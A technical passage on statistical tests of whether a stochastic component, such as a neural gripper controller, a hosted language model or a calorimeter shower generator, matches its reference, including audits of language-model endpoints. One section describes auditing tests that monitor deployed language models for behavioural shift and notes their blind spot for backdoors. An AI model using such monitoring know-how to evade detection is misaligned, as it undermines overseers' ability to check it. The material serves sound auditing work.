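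The weighting keeps opposite errors from cancelling. Suppose the reference's resting position has a standard deviation of 10 mm. The network places objects 1 mm too far left when the fingers start nearly closed and 1 mm too far right when they start wide open. With half the runs in each group and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10 mm, the squared discrepancy without weights is 0.00002, because the errors nearly cancel. With weights of 1 for pairs within a group and 0 for pairs across groups, it is 0.0029, about 150 times as large.

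Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, with suitable kernels, including Gaussian kernels of any bandwidth, the test's power to detect any fixed difference approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. In practice, as with the ordinary KSD, the power can still be very low when the error is in how often the output falls in each of several separate clusters. A second version of the test also returns the inputs where the reference fits worst. They demonstrated it on a model of where New York taxis drop off passengers, given the pick-up point. They found the first version better for differences spread over all inputs and the second better for local ones.

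If the reference is only a simulator, the tester can use a nearest-neighbour test from Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*. The tester runs both maps once at each random input. For two neighbouring inputs u and v, let X be the network's outputs and Y the reference's. The tester calculates

$$H=k(X_u,X_v)+k(Y_u,Y_v)-k(X_u,Y_v)-k(Y_u,X_v)$$

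and averages H over each input's nearest neighbours. As the inputs become denser, this average approaches the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two maps, averaged over inputs. If the maps are equal, H has mean zero even when u and v are far apart, because X and Y have the same distribution at each input.

The basic test's threshold comes from a normal distribution, so its 5% limit on false rejections holds only approximately, for large samples. The proof requires the number of neighbours to grow more slowly than the 1/44th power of the number of inputs. That power is only 1.4 for a million inputs, so in practice the tester has to use a fixed number of neighbours.

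Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version whose limit on false rejections holds at any sample size. At each input, the tester draws one baseline output and at least 20 comparison outputs from the reference. The tester then calculates the statistic against the baseline for the network's outputs and for each set of comparison outputs. If the network equals the reference and there are 20 comparison sets, all 21 statistics are equally likely to be the most extreme. The tester therefore rejects equality at the 5% level if the network's statistic is the most extreme. This argument works for any statistic, so a tester who can sample from the reference could also use it to set the threshold for the Stein test.

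Running the network and the reference independently allows an exact permutation test that needs only one run of the reference per input. If the two maps are equal, swapping their outputs at an input does not change the distribution of the data, so the tester can build the test by swapping outputs at random.

Chatterjee and colleagues applied their method to a task very similar to the gripper's, checking whether a fast learned emulator reproduces a slower simulator. One of their examples was a network that generates synthetic redshifts for images of galaxies. They also tested whether an image classifier's probabilities were accurate, and the test detected both the inaccuracy and the improvement after a correction.

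The power of the nearest-neighbour test also approaches 1 for any fixed difference. This doesn't contradict the example of the network that drops objects in a fine pattern. With enough inputs, neighbours lie closer together than the width of the pattern, but the tester doesn't know how many inputs are enough. In six dimensions, even with a million random inputs, an input is typically about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour.

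### Inputs with many coordinates

Neighbours become less useful as the number of coordinates grows, because all the inputs end up far apart. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces neighbours with two auxiliary networks. It uses half the data to train one network to imitate the component and the other to imitate the reference. At each input in the other half, it compares the real outputs with the networks' outputs, using a formula like H. It then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results.

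Training and testing on separate data ensures that errors in the auxiliary networks don't bias the statistic when the maps are equal. The 5% limit still holds only for large samples. The proof also requires the auxiliary networks' errors to shrink to zero, however slowly, as the data grow. Jin and colleagues don't prove that any particular network meets this condition.

In Jin and colleagues' main simulation, one map's output follows the sum of two input coordinates, or the single coordinate if there is only one. The other map reverses the sign of this dependence on a set share of runs. The table gives the percentage of 500 repetitions in which each test detected the difference, with 800 inputs per test. The last column shows results for a kernel regression test included for comparison.

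| Input coordinates | Share reversed | Auxiliary networks | Nearest neighbours | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 44% | 89% |
| 10 | 20% | 18% | 24% | 60% |
| 200 | 40% | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 81% | 21% | 18% |

The older methods are better for a gripper with two or three input coordinates. The auxiliary networks help when the input is an image or a long list of measurements, most of which don't affect the output. When the maps did not differ, the networks gave false rejections in 4% to 6% of the repetitions, consistent with the 5% limit.

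The simulations also show why an ordinary MMD test on input-output pairs isn't enough. When inputs had 200 or more coordinates, that test detected the difference in less than 7% of repetitions, even when 80% of runs were reversed. Jin and colleagues prove that when inputs have many coordinates and are all about equally far apart, the test compares only the overall distributions of outputs. A network that gives the right outputs for the wrong inputs could then pass.

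If the engineers have only two separate logs and can't rerun either map, they need further assumptions. Lee and colleagues offer two methods. One converts any conditional independence test into a test for two logs by discarding a few records at random. The other gives more weight to records whose inputs are more common in the other log, then applies an ordinary two-sample test. The second method depends on an accurate estimate of how much more common each input is in one log than in the other.

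### Finding where the maps differ

From a single verdict for the whole range, the engineers can't tell which grasp settings to fix. In *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) test every input at once. They fit a smooth curve to each map's outputs and calculate an error bound for each curve at every input. They reject equality wherever the gap between the curves exceeds the sum of the two error bounds. To compare whole distributions instead of average outputs, they fit the curves to kernel features, so that the gap at an input estimates the MMD there.

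The limit on false rejections holds at any sample size and for all inputs simultaneously. Under one set of assumptions, the tester can choose each new input based on earlier results, and so concentrate on inputs that look suspicious. In simulations with 100 points per data set, the test was more sensitive than an earlier global test when the maps differed only in a rarely sampled region.

But the guarantee requires limits on the noise and on how sharply the average output can vary with the input. The second limit has the same role as L in the grid method. Massiani and colleagues call such quantities "inaccessible in practice" and replace the theoretical bounds with estimates from resampled data. The estimated bounds were much narrower and kept to the error limit in their simulations, but they have not been proven valid.

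| Test | What the tester needs | Does the limit on false rejections hold at any sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Stein | Gradient of the reference's log density | Yes, if the tester sets the threshold by sampling from the reference |
| Nearest neighbours | One run of each map per input | Only with the resampling or swapping method |
| Auxiliary networks | One run of each map per input, and two more trained networks | No |
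| Fitted curves | Limits on the noise and on how sharply the average output varies | Yes, but not with the resampled bounds |

All of these are exact-match tests, so a pass may mean only that the tester used too few inputs.

The fitted curves could also support an equivalence test. If the error bounds hold, the true gap at any input is at most the estimated gap plus the two error bounds. The network would pass if this total were below the margin at every input. The margin would be in MMD, not TV. The engineers would also have to justify the limit on how sharply the outputs vary, because a bad network can pass if that limit is too low.

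## Running the test on real components

The calculations so far assume that the component doesn't change, the runs are independent, and the tester planned the test before seeing any results. Real tests often violate at least one of these assumptions, and a bad component can then pass. A sound working order has five steps:

1. Freeze the component and the reference.
2. Write down the distance, the margin, the inputs, the number of runs and the rule for stopping.
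3. Draw fresh samples.
4. Run the test as planned.
5. Report the upper bound on the distance and what it covers.

### Freezing the component and the plan

Freezing has to cover everything that affects the output, including the weights, the software, the numerical precision and the random sampling settings. Even a small change to the weights can measurably alter the output. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) further trained the language model Llama-3 8B on computer code at a very low learning rate. After 42 steps, their test detected the change more than half the time using the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, which are unrelated to code.

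If the component changes during a test, the result describes a mixture of versions that nobody will use. A two-sample test comparing the first half of the outputs with the second half can detect such a change.

The written plan prevents the tester from choosing a kernel, a set of bins or a margin because it gives the desired verdict. As with trying several bandwidths, such a choice invalidates the error limit. The tester can check the whole procedure, including any tuning, by running it repeatedly on components for which the right answer is known:

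- An exact-match test should reject in about 5% of repetitions or fewer when both samples come from the reference.
- An equivalence test with a TV margin of 0.05 should pass in about 5% of repetitions or fewer when the "component" is the reference with 5% of its outputs replaced by one that the reference never produces. Its TV from the reference is then exactly 0.05.

Clearly higher rates mean that the procedure is faulty, most often because it used the same data for tuning and testing.

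### Fresh and independent samples

A network learns the chance fluctuations in its training data as well as the underlying distribution. In *Calomplification*, Bieringer, Butter and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 1,000 simulated particle showers and compared its output with 218,000 showers not used in training. Where the training set happened to have too many or too few showers of some kind, the network's output tended to have the same error. A comparison with the training set would have counted these errors as agreement.

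An extreme case is the component described earlier that stores simulator runs and replays them at random. Its TV distance from the table of training frequencies is 0, but its distance from the simulator can be close to 1. A tester can detect this problem by replacing the training data with fresh reference runs and checking whether the distance grows. Buhmann, Gaede and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *CaloClouds II* by simulating 524,000 showers for training and another 500,000 for scoring.

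Fresh samples can still depend on one another. Suppose a server stores each result and returns it ten times, so that 500 runs of the gripper network contain only 50 independent outcomes. In the drop-rate example, with a reference rate of 10% and a margin of 0.05, the component passed if it dropped between 34 and 61 objects in 500 runs. With the repeated results, it passes only if 4, 5 or 6 of the 50 independent outcomes are drops. A component at the margin, with a true rate of 15%, then passes about 32% of the time instead of 4%.

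A real component's outputs may not be independent. Gao and colleagues note that one language-model provider disclosed using "semantic caching", which reuses stored answers for similar requests. Repeated simulator seeds and consecutive states from one trajectory also produce dependent outputs. The signs of dependence are more identical outputs than chance would produce, or a correlation between each output and the next. The tester can request runs with separate seeds, or count each group of linked runs as a single observation.

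### An inexact reference

A component sometimes has more than one legitimate reference. For example, the published weights of a language model give slightly different outputs in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and a service may reasonably use either. Gao and colleagues therefore test a service against both and flag it only if both tests reject equality. Because both must reject, the chance of wrongly flagging a service stays within the 1% limit they set for each test, with no correction for multiple testing. The same is true when a component must pass under every kernel on a list.

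An equivalence test needs a correction when a component can pass by being close to either of two references. A bad component then has two chances to pass, so each test has to run at 2.5% to keep the overall chance of passing it within 5%. The engineers' proof also has to hold for both references.

The tester can first check whether the reference is inexact by comparing samples from it on two machines or two software versions. If these samples differ by more than expected by chance, the component may not be the cause of a difference between it and one of them.

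### Stopping when the result looks good

The 5% limit on false passes applies when the tester does the equivalence test once, after a number of runs chosen in advance. If the tester instead repeats the test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first pass, a component exactly at the margin passes about 17% of the time. With no limit on the number of batches, that component is certain to pass eventually.

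Anytime-valid tests remain valid however often the tester looks at the results. One way to build one is testing by betting, in which the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the null hypothesis. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against it.

For the gripper, take the null hypothesis that the drop rate is at least 15%. After each run, the tester multiplies the money by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, if the object stayed in the gripper, and by 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, if it dropped. At a true rate of 15%, the average multiplier is

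$$0.85\times\frac{0.90}{0.85}+0.15\times\frac{0.10}{0.15}=1,$$

and at higher rates it is below 1. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the money ever reaches 20 units. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the chance of this is at most 1 in 20 when the null hypothesis is true. A tester who stops on reaching 20 units still has at most one unit on average, so at most one attempt in 20 can end with 20 units.

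A second series of bets, against a rate of 5% or less, completes the equivalence test. The component passes once each series has reached 20 units, even if one has since fallen below that level. For a component that matches the reference, the first series takes about 280 runs on average and the second about 160. The fixed test took 500 runs. But the number of runs varies a lot, and about one test in 20 needs 700 or more for the first series alone.

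These bets work best if the true drop rate is 10%. A component that drops 13% of objects is within the margin but has only about an even chance of ever passing, because at that rate the money tends to shrink. The tester can improve the bets by adapting them to earlier runs, and the error limit still holds as long as the tester fixes each bet before seeing the run it applies to.

### Reporting the bound

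A complete report on the drop rate might read: "With 95% confidence, version 3 of the network drops objects at setting 17 at a rate within 0.05 of the reference's." It would also give the reference's version, the number of runs and the stopping rule. Reporting "no significant difference" is not enough, because that result doesn't limit how far apart the two rates could be.

The report also has to include the number of failed attempts. If a developer trains 20 versions that all lie exactly at the margin and tests each one at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developer can keep that chance to at most 5% by testing the first version at the 2.5% level, the second at 1.25%, and so on, halving the level each time, because the levels never add up to more than 5% however many versions follow.

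### Monitoring after deployment

Betting suits a deployed component because its outputs arrive one at a time and nobody knows in advance when something will go wrong. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use it to compare a changed language model with the version that an auditor approved. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. Let b be the approved model's score and b′ the changed model's. After each prompt, the auditor multiplies the money by

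$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where φ is a small neural network that tries to tell the two models' scores apart, and ε is the tolerance. The auditor trains φ only on earlier prompts, so no score influences the bet placed on it.

The distance is the largest difference between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network φ can achieve. If it is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole monitoring period. If the distance is only slightly above ε, the auditor may never raise the alarm, because the money can shrink in most runs even though the average multiplier exceeds 1. Richter and colleagues guarantee eventual detection only if the learned bets keep growing the money fast enough.

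The test was first run on versions of three language models whose safety training had been removed by further training. With the tolerance ε set to zero, it detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. ε was then set to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama-3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. In every repetition with 4,000 prompts, the test still detected all five versions that had been trained further on unrelated tasks. In a translation task, it distinguished Llama-3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every repetition after 100 prompts.

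Like the robust tests described earlier, this one can flag a model as too far away but can't show that it is close. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to catch isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter the output only for rare inputs. Their distance compares only scores, so two models with very different answers can look alike if the answers are equally toxic.

A long period of acceptable performance can also delay an alarm. Suppose a gripper monitor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis that the drop rate is at most 10%, with bets designed for a rate of 15%. After 1,000 runs at 10%, its money has typically fallen to about 0.00002 units. If the rate then rises to 15%, the alarm takes roughly 1,100 more runs, compared with about 250 for a monitor that has just started. The engineers can avoid this by dividing the initial unit into parts, starting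 a new series of bets with one part each week, and raising the alarm when the combined money reaches 20 units.

### Case 1: language-model services

Companies that serve language models over the internet can cut costs by storing the weights with less precision, which changes the output distribution. Gao and colleagues asked whether users, who see only text, could detect such changes in models whose original weights are public. Anyone with enough computing power can run the original model as the reference.

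Their prompts were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and each model continued them for up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). A token vocabulary can exceed 100,000 entries, so two continuations are almost never identical, and a test that counts exact matches would find very few. They used an MMD test with the Hamming kernel, which measures the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Continuations of different prompts have similarity zero, so the test compares the models prompt by prompt.

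With an average of ten samples per prompt, or 250 from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of change, including watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) and weights stored in 8 or 4 bits. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It almost always detected a swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75% for some pairs.

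The kernel achieves this sensitivity by ignoring how tokens combine, so the squared MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the reference outputs "hot stove" half the time and "cold drink" the other half, while the component outputs "hot drink" and "cold stove" equally often. Each word appears at its position with the same frequency in both models, so the MMD is zero although the TV is 1. Even a perfect estimate of the MMD couldn't show that two models have the same output distribution.

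In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. The endpoints covered four Llama models and nine providers, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 endpoints. Eight failed on the Wikipedia prompts, and three more failed only on coding problems or general instructions, so an audit using only Wikipedia prompts would have missed them. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the results before publication.

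For some flagged endpoints the difference was large. The squared MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the published weights was about 0.03, similar to the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, though. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39).

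Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same method less reliable. When they replaced smaller models with 8-bit versions, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than rejecting at random. Power also fell for a larger model when only some of its replies came from a substitute. The two studies are consistent, because a median of 77.4% across kinds of change is weak evidence of how well the method detects one particular change to one particular model.

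Cai and colleagues also point out that even a reputable provider's output can be far from the reference by this measure, because providers use different software to run the same weights. The researchers asked several services for each model's most likely answer to 100 questions, and no answer exactly matched the one they had generated themselves. A rejection therefore shows that the output distributions differ, but not that a provider has substituted another model.

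Other checks based on text did no better at detecting reduced precision. Classifiers trained to distinguish the original models' text from that of 8-bit versions were right about half the time. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The similar scores may mean that the lower precision is harmless for such questions, but they don't show that the distributions are close.

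The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are more informative, as the earlier TV formula suggests. However, many services don't reveal them, and Cai and colleagues found that these values vary slightly between processors and software versions even with the same weights. They see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which weights and software it is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3%. If a tester has certified one frozen version, the hardware can show that the service is still running it. This enforces the first step of the working order, but it doesn't measure any distance.

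The audits showed that 11 endpoints differed from both references, and they estimated by how much. They didn't certify the other 20, because they tested only for an exact match and had limited power.

### Case 2: replacing a particle-physics simulator

Geant4 is the standard program for simulating how particles interact with a detector. One of its most computationally demanding tasks is simulating the calorimeter, a block of dense material in which an incoming particle sets off a shower of others and deposits its energy. Neural generators are much faster, and Buhmann and colleagues report a speed-up of 46 times on a single processor for their fastest version. The generator is a stochastic map from the particle's energy to the energy deposited in each small volume, or voxel, of the calorimeter. Geant4 is a reference that physicists can sample from but can't write down as a formula.

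*CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 generators on four sets of showers, with 368 to 40,500 voxels per shower. Participants trained their generators on one set of Geant4 showers, and the organisers scored the generators on another.

The first kind of score compares histograms of quantities that physicists use, such as the total energy or the width of a shower. If a share p(y) of the Geant4 showers and a share q(y) of the generated showers fall in bin y, the separation power is

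$$S=\sum_y\frac{\big(p(y)-q(y)\big)^2}{2\,\big(p(y)+q(y)\big)} .$$

The separation power S is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap. The total variation distance (TV) between them always lies between S and √S, so when S is 0.0001, the TV can still be as high as 0.01.

Krause and colleagues also compared ten pairs of Geant4 samples to show what a perfect generator would score. This baseline is useful because even two samples from the same simulator never have identical histograms. However, a score within the range of those ten pairs doesn't prove that a generator is close to Geant4, and even a perfect generator can score above that range by chance. If the comparisons were independent, a perfect generator would exceed all ten about one time in 11 for each histogram, and the study examined dozens of them.

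For photon showers, the best generators scored close to the top of the Geant4 range on most quantities. One generator, CaloDiffusion, did well on nearly all of them but poorly on total energy, one of the most important.

### Classifier tests

Separate histograms can miss errors in how quantities vary together. A classifier two-sample test can detect such errors by training a second network to tell generated showers from Geant4 showers, then measuring its success on showers it hasn't seen. Krause and colleagues used 80,000 photon showers from each source for training, 20,000 for choosing the best version of the classifier and 21,000 for the final score. They trained ten classifiers for each generator and averaged the results. The classifier also receives the incoming particle's energy, so it tests input-output pairs.

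The usual score is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen generated shower a higher score for being generated than a randomly chosen Geant4 shower. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

An AUC implies a minimum TV. At any threshold, the share of generated showers that the classifier calls suspicious can exceed the share of Geant4 showers by at most the TV. This limits the area under the curve, and rearranging gives

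$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUC})} .$$

The best photon generators had AUCs around 0.6, so their TV from Geant4 was at least about 0.11. If the classifier were the best possible, the TV would also be at most 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Nobody can confirm that a trained classifier is the best possible, so only the lower bound is reliable. An AUC of 0.5 might mean that the generator is excellent or that the classifier failed to learn.

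The third kind of score compares a set of summary quantities together. The kernel physics distance (KPD) is a version of MMD. The Fréchet physics distance (FPD) fits a normal distribution to each set of showers and calculates the distance between the two fits. For some photon generators, the KPD was consistent with zero even though the FPD and the classifiers clearly detected differences. A tester using only the KPD would have concluded that those generators matched Geant4.

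Different scores can also rank generators differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Generative Models in Calorimeter Shower Simulation* (Ahmad, Venkataswamy and Fox, 2024) compares three generators on the same data. The table shows AUCs from classifiers that take the voxels as input, and FPDs in thousandths. Lower is better for both.

| Showers | Score | CaloDiffusion | CaloScore | CaloINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
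| Photons, 368 voxels | AUC | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Photons, 368 voxels | FPD | 25 | 4.7 | 86 |
| Electrons, 6,480 voxels | AUC | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Electrons, 6,480 voxels | FPD | 53 | 37 | 1,045 |

CaloDiffusion has the best AUC in both cases, and CaloScore has the best FPD. For photons, CaloScore also has a better AUC than CaloDiffusion (0.60 versus 0.70) when the classifier uses summary quantities instead of voxels. A developer who chose the score after seeing these results could present either generator as the better one, which is another reason to fix the distance in advance.

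One result in the same study shows why an AUC needs checking. On the largest data set, CaloINN has an AUC of 0.39 from voxels but 0.997 from summary quantities. An AUC well below 0.5 means the classifier ranked unseen showers in the wrong order more often than chance would, so the low value probably comes from a fault in the training or evaluation, not from a good generator.

### What the physicists' validation establishes

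*Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review of these methods by Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), concludes that a yes-or-no test of equality is the wrong goal, because with enough samples it will reject any generator. It recommends measuring how large the remaining differences are and where they occur, using several methods because none detects every kind of error.

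Classifiers help to locate errors. If C(x) is the classifier's estimated probability that shower x came from Geant4, and it trained on equal numbers from each source, then

$$w(x)=\frac{C(x)}{1-C(x)}$$

estimates how many times as likely x is under Geant4 as under the generator. Weights far above 1 mark showers that the generator produces too rarely, and weights near 0 mark those it produces too often. Physicists can then examine these showers to find out what they have in common. As a check, they can weight each generated shower by w(x) and see whether the histograms now agree with Geant4. If they don't, the classifier is wrong. If they do, it may still be wrong about combinations of quantities that the histograms don't show.

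The tester can also estimate TV from the weights by averaging max(0, 1 − w(x)) over generated showers, since w(x) is the ratio of probabilities in the scoring formula from the section on needing fewer samples. But a classifier that misses a difference assigns weights near 1, which makes the estimate too low, so the estimate can't replace an upper confidence bound.

The community comparison detected differences even for the best photon generators and used several methods to estimate the size of those differences. It didn't certify any generator, and a TV margin for whole showers would probably be too strict. Krause and colleagues note that a classifier may respond to features that don't affect the physics analysis, such as tiny amounts of energy in faint voxels.

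A certificate for a single quantity is more realistic. Suppose an analysis depends only on a histogram of total energy with 100 bins, and physicists draw 100,000 fresh showers from Geant4 and 100,000 from the generator. If the generator were perfect, the observed TV plus an allowance for sampling error in both samples would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.05. The physicists would still have to show that their measurement can tolerate an error of that size, and the bound would hold only for the mix of incoming energies in the test.
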